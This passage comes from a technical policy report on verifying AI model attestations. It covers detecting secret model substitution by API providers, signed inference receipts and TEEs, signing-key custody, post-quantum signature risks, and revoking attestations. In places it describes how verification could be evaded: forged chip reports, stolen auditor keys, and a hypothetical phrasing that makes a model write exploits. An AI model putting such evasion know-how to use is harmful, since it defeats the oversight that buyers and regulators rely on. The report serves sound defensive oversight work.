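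All three weak results involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. In one of them, the method almost never raised an alarm, even when a quarter of 400 requests were swapped. API-TAIL also treats some compression as legitimate. With short answers, it raised alarms in at most about 1 percent of checks on services using 4-bit weights. An agency that considers compression a breach of contract would need another test.

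### What a monthly check would show

Two rates determine how useful such a test is to a buyer. The false-alarm rate is how often the test accuses an honest provider. Power is how often it detects a real substitution. API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on the 26 ordinary honest services, and below 0.5 percent on 22 of them. For an agency that makes one check of 200 requests each month, the results would be roughly these:

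| Provider | Alarm in one check | At least one alarm in 3 months | At least one alarm in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, like 22 of the 26 services | Under 0.5% | Under 1.5% | Under 6% |
| Honest, with the highest false-alarm rate | 6.9% | 19% | 58% |
| Swaps 10%, lowest of the 13 stronger results | 69% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| Swaps 10% for the previous release, short answers | 33% | 70% | 99% |
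| Swaps 10% for the previous release, hardest case | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

The figures assume that each month's result is independent of the others, but an honest provider with an unusual setup might set off alarms repeatedly. One service that openly adds its own system prompt set off alarms in 79 percent of checks with short answers and 99 percent of checks with longer ones.

The likelihood that an alarm is correct also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 providers use a different model for a tenth of their requests. If the check catches 69 percent of those providers and wrongly flags 6.9 percent of the honest ones, the agency would get about 35 correct alarms and 66 false ones. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, nearly nine in ten alarms would be correct. Since the agency won't know which rate applies to its provider, it should treat a first alarm as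 a reason to repeat the check and ask questions, not to cancel the contract. Each check cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

Both the rank-based test and API-TAIL need a copy of the model's weights, which is the main obstacle to using them. They suit an agency that buys an open model from a hosting company. If the weights are secret, as with Heron, only Alder or someone with inside access could run the tests. The agency could compare a reseller's answers with those from Alder's own service, as Zhang and colleagues did for GPT-5, but it would have no independent reference for checking Alder's service.

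### Signed receipts for individual answers

A cooperating provider can attach a signed receipt to each answer. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a simple format. The receipt contains a digest of the request, the model's name, the time, and whether the system allowed the request. The draft warns that a valid receipt doesn't show that the named model ran, because the issuer fills in the name. The receipt also contains no digest of the answer.

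A TEE can supply the missing evidence by signing a report for each answer, as in *Attestable Audits*. Chueayen points to a separate draft, the Attested Inference Receipt, which defines a format for such reports. With such a receipt, the agency could check that the model digest matches the one in Northgate's record and that the other digests match the question it sent and the answer it received. If Alder updated Heron, the model digest would change, and the agency would know that the old test no longer covered the model.

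Running a model in a TEE slows it modestly. In 2025, Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights on one GPU with and without a TEE. The TEE reduced output by 15 percent when the server handled one request at a time, but by only 3 percent with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy service works. The 3 percent figure is close to the slowdown Asad and Grunseid measured in 2026 for a far larger model. Providers also have to adapt their software and publish enough of it for customers to check what the TEE is running.

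A mathematical proof could also serve as a receipt, but producing one takes much more computation, even with Solberg's faster system. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate that an earlier system would take about 18 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token answer.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

The provider could sign each answer together with the question and settings, and a checker could later recompute a random sample, so the provider wouldn't have to prove every answer. If a different model had produced 1 percent of the answers, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The provider couldn't plausibly deny sending that answer, because it would have signed it.

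Identical models can give slightly different outputs, which makes it difficult to tell whether the tested model is answering. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. A machine that rounded to whole numbers would compute (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 1,001. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference may change one token, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 tries, even though the software always chose the most likely token. When Cai and colleagues compared several services with their own copies of two models, the answers to 100 questions never matched exactly.

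*DiFR* gets around this by having the checker grade the provider's answer instead of writing a new one. To choose a token, common software takes the model's score ℓ for each candidate, adds a random number g multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the highest total. If the provider reveals the seed, the number from which the software generates its random numbers, the checker can reproduce them. At each position, the checker computes

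δ = (ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ) − (ℓⱼ + T × gⱼ)

where i is the token the checker would have chosen and j is the one the provider sent. If they are the same, δ is zero. Rounding differences usually produce small values, while a wrong model produces more frequent or larger ones. In the experiments with honest setups, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

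Smaller changes took more text to detect. Karvonen and colleagues needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when only the model's working memory was compressed. For one model, they couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the legitimate setups used different types of GPU. Switching between two legitimate software packages also changed the output about as much as compressing the memory did. The agency and Alder would therefore have to agree in advance on how much the output can vary and still count as coming from the same model.

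This approach adds no computing for the provider. The checker can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as a model can write one, so recomputing 1 percent of all answers would take about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the original computing. But the checker needs the weights and sees the sampled questions, which may contain residents' personal details. For Heron, Northgate could do the work inside a TEE, as it did for the test.

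Providers can also remove much of the variation at its source. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models, have adopted a method for producing repeatable answers. *LLM-42*'s own method lets the server work normally, then checks the tokens and goes back if one doesn't match the repeatable result. Providers could reserve this for tasks such as audits. *Vosti* (September 2026) describes a system that gives results identical to the last bit, at speeds comparable to ordinary servers when most of the work is writing answers. A checker could then demand an exact match, but only with the same model and deployment setup.

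Commercial receipts are still a niche product. By the end of 2025, Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that run open models inside TEEs, let customers get a signature for an individual answer. The largest developers do not appear to offer receipts that tie each answer to a digest of the weights, so customers of their main services still have to trust the developer about which model is answering.

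## Who should hold the signing keys?

Every signed record described so far, from Northgate's test result to a receipt for a single answer, depends on someone's private key. A regulator that requires attestations therefore has to decide whose keys it will accept. The signer could be the developer, an independent auditor, a government institute, the maker of the chip that runs the test, or several of these together.

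| Key holder | What its signature means | What it could falsify | Who could pressure it | What a thief could do with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Alder stands by this statement about its own model | Almost anything in the record | Its managers and investors; its home government | Sign false records about Alder's models, or pass off altered files as Heron |
| Auditor | Northgate ran this test and got this result | The result, the date, or whether it ran the test at all | The client that pays it; governments where it operates | Sign false records about any model Northgate might test |
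| Government institute | A public body ran the test and got this result | The same things as an auditor | Ministers, and companies with influence over them | Sign false records that carry official authority |
| Chip maker | A genuine chip loaded this program | Which program ran, and so any result | Its home government | Imitate one chip with that chip's key, or all of them with the maker's own key |
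| Any three of five holders | Three parties vouch for the same statement | Anything, but only if three collude | Anyone with power over three of them | Nothing, until the thief has three keys |

Regulators have to rely on the developer's key for some statements. Only Alder knows which weights it sells as Heron and which filter it runs in its own data center, so Alder has to sign those statements. A stolen key would do limited damage as long as relying parties accept it only for Alder's own models.

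The theft of an auditor's key would do more damage than the theft of a developer's key. If Northgate tests models for 25 developers, a thief could sign a perfect score for any of them, or for a model that Northgate has never seen. Northgate's genuine records would also become doubtful, except those that a log showed were made before the theft. The auditor whose records are most widely accepted is therefore the most attractive target.

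A government institute doesn't depend on developers for its income, and it may have access to secret information that a private auditor lacks. But its government may want a domestic company to succeed, or may use the model in its military, so other countries have reason to be wary of its signature. In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a root certificate from a state authority, which would have let the government read their encrypted web traffic. In August, Mozilla and Google made their browsers reject the certificate, even on devices where users had installed it. A state can order its own citizens to trust a key it creates, but it needs the cooperation of relying parties elsewhere.

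### Certificate authorities and DigiNotar

The web has relied on outside signers, called certificate authorities, for decades. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser accepts the bank's certificate only if its chain of signatures ends at a root certificate on a list kept by the maker of the browser or operating system. Before issuing a certificate, an authority checks that the applicant controls the website, for example by asking the applicant to put a certain file on it. Most authorities on the list can sign a certificate for any website, so one careless authority puts all websites at risk.

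In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the break-in for the security company Fox-IT in *Black Tulip*. The intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on June 17, reached the network that held its certificate servers on July 1, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. Attackers used one of the false certificates to pose as Google and could have read the email of people who thought their connection was secure. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran.

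DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on July 19, revoked the false certificates it knew of, and believed it had contained the problem. It had missed the false certificate for Google, which became public on August 28. Chrome warned a user in Iran because Google had built the correct keys for its own sites into the browser.

The intruder could use DigiNotar's signing keys without copying them. DigiNotar kept the keys in a locked room, in a hardware security module, which is a device designed so that keys can't leave it. But whoever controls a server connected to such a device can have it sign things while a key is active. Staff activated the keys with smartcards, and DigiNotar could produce almost no records of when they had done so. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that some servers had been signing routine lists automatically, which meant that those servers' keys were active.

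Northgate's key could be stolen in the same way if it were left active on a server. It would be safer for an employee to compare each record with the test results on a separate machine, insert a card holding the key to sign the record, and then remove the card. This is practical for an auditor that signs a few dozen records a year, but not for a service that signs a receipt for every answer.

DigiNotar generally stored its logs on the certificate servers, and the intruder had tampered with them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates, but so they couldn't rule out others, some of which might have looked almost identical to genuine ones. No one could safely rely on any certificate from the affected servers, including those that the Dutch government used for its online services. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*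 reports that browser makers moved to reject all of the company's certificates. The Dutch state took over DigiNotar's operations on September 3, and the company was bankrupt before the end of the month. If Northgate failed like this, every agency that had relied on it alone would need new evidence at the same time.

### A log needs readers

After the DigiNotar attack, engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for web certificates. Chrome has required certificate authorities to log new certificates since 2018. A website's owner can search the logs for false certificates. In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had not authorized. A subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued it during a test. Browser makers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates after more failures emerged.

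A more recent case shows how unauthorized certificates can go unnoticed when nobody checks the logs. The address 1.1.1.1 belongs to a service that the internet company Cloudflare runs to help devices find websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for this address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare learned of them only when other people reported them. According to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare’s 1.1.1.1 DNS privacy risked by unauthorized certificates*, the first public report came on September 3, 2025, from a researcher who had found three certificates issued in May. These had gone unnoticed for four months, although *Mis-issued certificates for 1.1.1.1 DNS service pose a threat to the Internet* (2025) notes that software can search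 the logs automatically and that the certificates were easy to recognize as wrong. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

A false attestation would be much harder to spot than a false certificate. Google knows which certificates it has requested, so it can recognize one it didn't request. Northgate could likewise recognize a thief's records. But if Northgate itself invented a score of 98.2 percent for Heron, the entry would look like an honest one. Alder would have no reason to complain about a flattering score, and anyone else would have to repeat the test to discover the fraud. If Northgate had invented 20 results and a regulator repeated a random 5 percent of logged tests, the regulator would have about a 64 percent chance of choosing at least one invented result. A law that requires a log should also assign someone to check it and pay for the work.

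Relying parties can also protect themselves by accepting fewer issuers. The security blog Unmitigated Risk reported that Windows trusted Fina but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not, and counted only about 201 unexpired certificates from Fina's issuing system. Windows users were thus exposed to risk from an authority that few of them needed. A public buyer could keep a short list of issuers and accept each one only for certain claims. For example, it might accept Northgate for cybersecurity tests but not for child safety tests.

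### Chip makers and foreign regulators

The root of trust for a TEE's signature is the manufacturer, such as Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or Amazon, that certified the chip's key. An employee with access to a manufacturer's root key could certify a key that isn't inside any chip, then use it to sign a report of a test that never took place.

All four companies are American, which creates a problem for regulators in other countries. If the US government had secretly ordered a manufacturer to certify a false key, a Brazilian regulator who received a TEE's report about Heron couldn't tell from the signature. The United States could also use export rules to cut off the supply of chips or the services needed to check their reports. Running the same test on chips from several manufacturers, as *Attestable Audits* suggests, would protect the regulator against a mistake or a dishonest employee at one company,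 but less so against a government with authority over all of them.

Ansari found no mechanism for overseeing models in use that would be adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. International agreements could help by creating shared certification authorities, which Ansari notes no country can build alone. Some proposals would go further and put keys in AI chips to check compliance with treaties.

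Researchers with physical access to machines have recovered attestation keys from current processors. Intel and AMD do not design their TEEs to stop such attacks, and leave physical security to whoever runs the building. This is reasonable when a hospital rents a server from a large cloud company, because the company guards its data centers and has little to gain from attacking a customer.

In an audit, however, the machine may belong to Alder, which has a reason to forge the chip's reports. If Alder recovered one key, it could sign a report for any program and any score, and the report would appear to come from a protected machine. A regulator could reduce this risk by accepting reports only from particular chips, housed in a building that Alder doesn't control, and by sending inspectors to confirm that the chips are still there. Without these precautions, the regulator should treat a report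 from Alder's own machine as a statement by Alder, which would be hard but not impossible to fake.

### Requiring several signatures

A regulator could instead require signatures from several parties, such as any three of five approved issuers. The simplest method is to collect separate signatures and count the valid ones. Another method, threshold signing, splits one private key into five shares, and any three holders can together produce a single signature. Separate signatures are usually better for attestations because they show which parties vouched for the record.

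Suppose each issuer would mistakenly approve a false record 5 percent of the time. If two issuers err independently, both will approve it 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Requiring more signatures lowers the risk further but gives more parties the chance to delay a true record. If each issuer is also unavailable 5 percent of the time, the common arrangements compare as follows.

| Signatures required | Chance that enough issuers approve a false record | Chance that too few issuers are available |
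|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Five of five | 0.00003% | 23% |

Three of five does well on both measures, and it also means that a thief would have to steal three keys. But these figures hold only if the issuers err independently. If two issuers each err with probability p, the chance that both do so is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

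where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always err together). With p at 5 percent and ρ at 0.1, the chance of a joint error is already 0.7 percent, nearly three times as high as before. At 0.5 it is 2.6 percent. At 1 it is 5 percent, so the second signature adds nothing.

Issuers' errors can be correlated. For example, two auditors may use the same faulty grading program, or both may want Alder's business. Three of the five issuers may be in one country, whose government could pressure them all. To get most of the benefit, a regulator should choose issuers with different funding sources, governments and testing methods. Each must also do its own test, because an auditor that only reads and signs Northgate's report adds no new measurement.

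Several signatures can be misleading if each covers a different fact. Suppose Alder signs for the identity of the weights, a TEE for the score, and Northgate for the choice of test. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 14 percent. This arrangement can still be useful because each signer attests to what it is best placed to verify, but it doesn't provide the protection of three signers checking the same fact.

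For a routine purchase, such as a tool for drafting letters, the agency could reasonably accept Alder's signature on the weights and settings and Northgate's on the test. A hospital network or a national regulator might want a second test by a public institute, ideally with its own questions. Five issuers would be hard to justify except for the most dangerous capabilities, because each must pay for its own test and have access to the model.

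### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

All five signatures could fail at once if they depend on the same mathematics. This risk became more pressing on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced weaknesses they had found separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so correcting a program won't remove them. The companies reported them to the US government and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

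British officials have confirmed that the discovery is real and affects cryptography now in use, according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). US agencies said that it did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The public still doesn't know which methods are weak, what an attack would cost, or whether anyone else has discovered one. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

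Outside experts have had to guess at the problem from the government's advice. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for signatures based on most elliptic curves, a common type of cryptography, but accepted RSA and a 384-bit curve as temporary options. From this, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing, gave broader advice, telling people to assume that the problem affects "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (quoted in Tsai).

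If Valsorda is right, some attestations are more exposed than others. Intel's TDX reports use a 256-bit curve, for example, while AMD's and NVIDIA's reports use 384-bit curves. An attacker who could work out a private key from the public one wouldn't need to break into a data center or steal anything from Northgate.

### Signatures that have to last for years

Northgate's record expires after six months, but people may need it for much longer. If a resident sues the city in 2034 over a decision made using Heron, the court may want to know what the agency was told about Heron in 2026. Northgate would therefore have to re-sign the record with a newer method while the old one is still secure, and the agency should keep its own copy of the log.

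The agency's software has to be able to reject an old signing method as well as add a new one. If it accepts both, a forger will use the old one. Valsorda points out that logins and signatures become secure only when a system no longer accepts any vulnerable root key.

NIST has standardized two general-purpose post-quantum replacements, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA (ABI Research, *U.S. NIST Publishes Draft Guidance*). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), NIST's final guide to the change, identifies the older signature standards that products will have to abandon and the new ones they should adopt. The security expert Bruce Schneier was nonetheless surprised by the NSA's urgency because the post-quantum methods are all relatively new (*NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). He gave this warning days after Anthropic published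 a theoretical attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA. That attack is unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement.

In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers found that the lattice attack would need a large quantum computer and, against ML-DSA, far more computation than earlier attacks that were already impractical. The attack matters because it means that longer keys would add less security than experts had believed. The group expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the old methods much more easily. NIST (2026) also assessed Anthropic's results and said it remained confident in its standards.

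CIRG also encourages combining methods that rest on different mathematics. Northgate could sign each record with both ML-DSA, which relies on lattices, and SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions, and tell relying parties to require both signatures, so that a forger would have to break both. At the highest security level, an ML-DSA signature is about 4.6 kilobytes and an SLH-DSA signature is 30 to 50 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a 256-bit curve. The extra size hardly matters for a record issued twice a year, but the two signatures on a receipt for a chatbot's answer could be many times longer than the answer.

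Hardware is the hardest part to change. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, and the deadline for the rest of the federal government has moved from 2035 to 2030. Otto reports that the NSA considers the ability to replace a method at least as important as its strength. Before buying a machine, a public buyer that plans to rely on signed reports from its TEE should ask which signing method it uses and whether the manufacturer can replace that method.

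## How is an attestation withdrawn when it stops being true?

Northgate's record is valid until April 2027, but the city agency may have reason to stop relying on it much sooner. Northgate would then have to publish a revocation, and the agency would have to notice it. Web certificates have depended on the same two steps for decades, and both have often failed.

### Five reasons to withdraw a record

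| Trigger | Example | What stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | A thief signs records as Northgate | Records that Northgate signed before the theft |
| False claim | Northgate's grading program counted evasive answers as refusals | Nothing that depends on the count |
| Changed model | Alder retrains Heron or removes its output filter | The result for the old version |
| New way to elicit bad behavior | A researcher finds a phrasing that makes Heron write exploits | The count of 1,964 refusals on the original prompts |
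| Leaked or discredited test | Heron's training data turns out to include the test prompts | The count, though it may show only that Heron memorized the test |

Engineers designed certificate revocation mainly for stolen keys. *CRL and CRL entry extensions*, part of the industry's rules, lets an authority give reasons such as a compromised key, a change in the holder's name, a replaced certificate or a closed website. Authorities also revoke certificates they issued without a proper check, a failure that resembles an auditor's false claim. Code signing comes a little closer to covering behavior, since authorities can revoke the certificate of a publisher that signs malware.

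Few behavioral attestations exist, so nobody has counted how they fail, but stolen keys will probably cause a small share of the failures. Developers often update their hosted models, and people are constantly looking for new attacks. After an update or a newly discovered attack, the signed statement may still be accurate about Heron's past behavior, but it is no longer a guide to what Heron does now.

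A revocation notice should therefore give a reason and a date. After a key theft, the agency can use the date to work out which logged records it can still rely on. If the grading program was faulty, Northgate has to withdraw every record the program produced. A leak of test prompts may not require any withdrawal. Prompts that became public in November can't have influenced weights whose digest Northgate signed in October, so unless Heron can search the web, Northgate only needs to stop using those prompts to test later versions.

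### Why browsers ignored failed checks

The oldest method is a revocation list, which a certificate authority signs and republishes regularly. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) examines a list of 1,562 revoked certificates from Let's Encrypt, a large free authority. The list was valid for nine days, so a program that had saved a copy might not detect a new revocation for more than a week.

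With an online status check, a browser instead asks the authority about one certificate and gets a signed answer, which may also be valid for several days. The checks delay web pages and reveal to the authority which sites a person visits. They are also expensive to provide. At the start of 2025, Let's Encrypt was handling about 340 billion of them a month. A website can avoid some of these problems by fetching the signed answer itself and sending it with its certificate, which engineers call stapling.

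Browser makers also had to decide what to do when a status check got no answer. Under a hard-fail rule, the browser refuses the connection. This would block people on hotel Wi-Fi, where a login page often has to load first, and would let an attacker disable thousands of websites by overloading one authority. Browsers therefore mostly used soft-fail, accepting the certificate anyway. But an attacker who can intercept someone's connection to a bank can usually block the status check too. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by the Google engineer Adam Langley, compares soft-fail to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Chrome dropped most online checks and began sending users a short list of important revocations through its update system.

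Public buyers have an easier problem. Langley notes in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that online checks still make sense for signed programs and documents. Someone who can email a false file to the agency often can't interfere with its internet connection. The agency has only a few attestations to check, and nobody is waiting for a page to load. It could download Northgate's whole list every morning and call Northgate if the download failed.

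### Shorter certificate lifetimes

Certificate authorities and browser makers have responded to these problems by making certificates expire sooner. They set common rules through an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. In April 2025, 25 authorities and all four voting browser makers approved a schedule of reductions, with five authorities abstaining and none opposed (CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). PKI Solutions' *CA/Browser Forum Certificate Validity Updates 2025* (2025) gives the dates:

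| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

Certificates for signing software can last longer, but their maximum lifetime also fell from 39 months to 460 days on March 1, 2026 (CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31*, 2025).

The ballot's sponsors argued that browsers enforce expiry dates reliably, but revocation works only if several parties act. APNIC doubts that the change will help much against attackers who need only minutes, since a thief could still use a stolen key for weeks. The rules also allow certificates that last about a week, and exempt them from some revocation deadlines because they expire so soon.

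Behavioral attestations are harder to renew than web certificates, which a program can renew with almost no work. Northgate might have to repeat the test to renew a refusal rate honestly. It could instead leave the test record in force for six months and sign a short statement every week that it knows of no reason to withdraw the record. Alder would supply the latest statement with the record, much as a website staples a status answer to its certificate. If Northgate learned of a problem, it would stop signing. Each statement should repeat the date of the test, so that buyers don't take a new signature to mean that the test was repeated.

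### Nikon's signed photographs

In 2025, Nikon had to withdraw signed claims that were already in circulation. On August 27, it released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under C2PA, a standard for recording where an image came from. A photographer, Adam Horshack, soon found a flaw in the feature. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains that he moved a memory card from a camera without the signing feature to one that had it. He then used the multiple exposure mode to combine a picture on the card with a black frame shot with the lens cap on, and the camera signed the result as its own photograph.

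Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. This stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. About two weeks after the suspension, Nikon told customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. In the email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, Nikon wrote that the credentials on existing images "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

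Even then, false images kept passing. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available checking tools could look up revocations but didn't by default. When Horshack forced the tools to check, they rejected his images. Nikon couldn't change that default because other people maintained the tools.

As with SolarWinds, a genuine signer had signed something false, and no one had stolen a key. Honest photographers lost their credentials too, because no one could tell from a signature whether a photograph was real or made with Horshack's method. If a flaw in Northgate's test program let developers choose their own scores, Northgate would also have to withdraw honest developers' results. A regulator that requires attestations should also require that the software used to verify them check for revocations by default, and should test that software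 with a revoked record.

### Outdated firmware in chips

When a TEE signs a test result, relying parties also need to know whether the chip's own software is still secure. Intel can withdraw trust from old firmware without revoking the chip's key. The chip's report includes a security version number for each important component. When Intel fixes a flaw, it can raise the number, and it publishes signed reference data showing which versions are current. A relying party checks the report against this data to see whether the machine is up to date.

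Intel publishes new reference data when it discloses a flaw, but by default relying parties don't receive it until 12 months later. An Intel forum moderator, Scott_R_Intel, explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that customers who want it sooner must request the "early" version. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives February 10, 2026 as the early date for the latest TDX fixes and February 10, 2027 as the standard date. In December 2026, a regulator using the default could therefore accept a machine as up to date even though it lacked fixes published ten months earlier.

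Intel defends the grace period by saying that declaring machines outdated at once could cut off a large share of a service's users. This is a reasonable concern for a hospital's daily work, but not for an audit, which Northgate can postpone until someone has updated the machine. A regulator should ask for the early data when it checks audits, and could set its own, shorter grace period for machines in daily use.

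*Attestable Audits* includes a measurement of the TEE's base software in each signed report, so relying parties can reject a finished audit's report if that software version is later found to be vulnerable. But a flaw discovered in December doesn't show that anyone exploited it during an audit in October. The most practical response is usually to repeat the test on an updated machine.

### How long a buyer relies on a bad record

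Suppose Northgate's October 1 record is valid for 90 days instead of six months. On day 10, October 11, a researcher shows Northgate a phrasing that gets Heron to write working exploits. Northgate publishes a revocation on day 17, after a seven-day notice period. The agency checks for revocations every seven days, including on days 14 and 21.

| Arrangement | Agency stops relying on the record | Days after the flaw was found |
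|---|---|---|
| No checks | Day 90 | 80 |
| Weekly checks | Day 21 | 11 |
| Weekly checks, but the software reuses a saved list for nine days | Day 28 | 18 |
| Daily checks | Day 17 | 7 |
| Weekly checks, with the revocation published on day 11 | Day 14 | 4 |
| Weekly statements from Northgate, which stops signing them on day 10 | Day 14 | 4 |

Weekly checks eliminate 69 of the 80 days. Of the remaining 11, seven come from Northgate's delay in publishing and four from the agency's schedule, so faster publication would help more than daily checks. In the third row, the agency downloads a list on day 14 that is valid until day 23, so its software doesn't fetch a new one until the check on day 28. The table counts from the day the researcher reported the flaw, but Heron was vulnerable from the start. No revocation system could have protected the agency during the first ten days.

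Northgate may want to delay the revocation so that Alder can fix the flaw before attackers learn about it. But the revocation doesn't have to describe the attack. Northgate could state only that it no longer stands behind the result because of a new way to elicit bad behavior. Attackers would still learn that there is something to find, so a short delay can be justified if Alder can fix the flaw within a day or two.

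### Who may revoke, and how a developer can appeal

Northgate must be able to revoke its own records. Alder should have to report any change to Heron, but it should not be able to revoke the records, because a developer with that power could get rid of a bad test result. A website's owner can ask an authority to revoke its certificate. This is sensible for websites because the certificate protects the owner's identity.

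A regulator can't sign a revocation with Northgate's key, but it can publish its own list of records that public buyers must no longer accept. Browser makers have a similar power. The industry's rules bind a certificate authority only because browser makers and other software suppliers adopt and enforce them, as CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* acknowledges.

Outsiders will often find the problem first, as Horshack did. Under the code-signing rules in *Time within which CA must process the revocation request*, a certificate authority must begin investigating a reported problem within 24 hours. It must consider how many reports it has received and who made them when deciding what to do. Northgate could adopt the same deadline, but it should reproduce a reported flaw before revoking an attestation, because a competitor might send false reports.

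Alder might have a good answer to a report, for instance that the attack works only with the output filter off. Northgate could mark the record "under review" immediately and give Alder a few days to respond. A reviewer from outside Northgate could settle disagreements. The warning should stay visible in the meantime so that Alder can't appeal just to gain time. APNIC warns that authorities must never reverse a revocation, because the certificate doesn't record what happened. If Alder won after a revocation, Northgate should issue a new record that refers to the old one.

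Developers and customers can also go to court to stop a withdrawal. In July 2024, the certificate authority DigiCert discovered that it had left out an underscore in one of its checks that applicants controlled their websites. The rules required it to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours, but Alegeus, which runs payment systems for health benefits, obtained a court order to stop DigiCert from revoking its certificates. According to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), Alegeus told the court that it had to coordinate the change with hundreds of clients, and that its contracts generally promised them much more than a day's notice. Alegeus's main contract with DigiCert apparently had no relevant term on revocation.

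To get such an order in the United States, a company must show that it would probably win its case, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that the order serves the public interest (CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs*, 2025). A hospital about to lose its only model could plausibly argue several of these points. Contracts that rely on attestations should therefore specify who may revoke them, for what reasons and with how much notice.

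### When the only model loses its attestation

DigiCert postponed all the revocations, not only Alegeus's. DigiCert (2024) explained that some customers operating critical infrastructure couldn't replace their certificates in time without interrupting services. It offered more time in exceptional circumstances, but so many customers applied that its staff couldn't sort the urgent cases from the rest. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, reports that the company revoked 83,267 certificates in five days. Some customers never saw the warning, and others took the email for a scam.

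One participant in a discussion of the case (Ladd, 2024, *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system*) argued that authorities should revoke affected certificates as soon as they have a list of them. Critical systems would go down, but this would push their owners to keep spares and automate replacements. The argument is weaker for a hospital, where an outage could harm patients who had no say, but it is still a good reason to require a spare before an emergency.

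For an AI system, the spare could be a second model with its own attestation, which staff have already tried on their own work. It should come from a different developer, but even then the protection is incomplete, because an attack on one model often works on others. For some tasks, a paper procedure may be enough if staff still practice it.

The hospital should also check the reason for the revocation before it turns anything off. If the hospital uses Heron only to summarize patients' notes, a new way to make Heron write exploits may matter little. Evidence that Heron misreports drug doses would be much more serious. If the problem is a stolen key, Heron hasn't changed, and the hospital mainly needs a replacement record.

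Software could shut Heron down automatically whenever its attestation became invalid. This would protect a hospital whose staff missed the email. But a thief with Northgate's key could shut Heron down at every hospital that relied on Northgate, and a mistake could have the same effect. The software should at least distinguish a signed revocation from a failed check, so that a fault in Northgate's server doesn't stop anyone's work.

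The alternative is to notify the hospital and give it a grace period. Suppose the flaw causes a serious error in 1 of 10,000 answers and the staff use 2,000 answers a day. A five-day grace period would then lead to about one extra serious error. If working without Heron for those five days would cause more harm than that, the hospital should keep using it, ideally with a person checking the answers, while it prepares a replacement.

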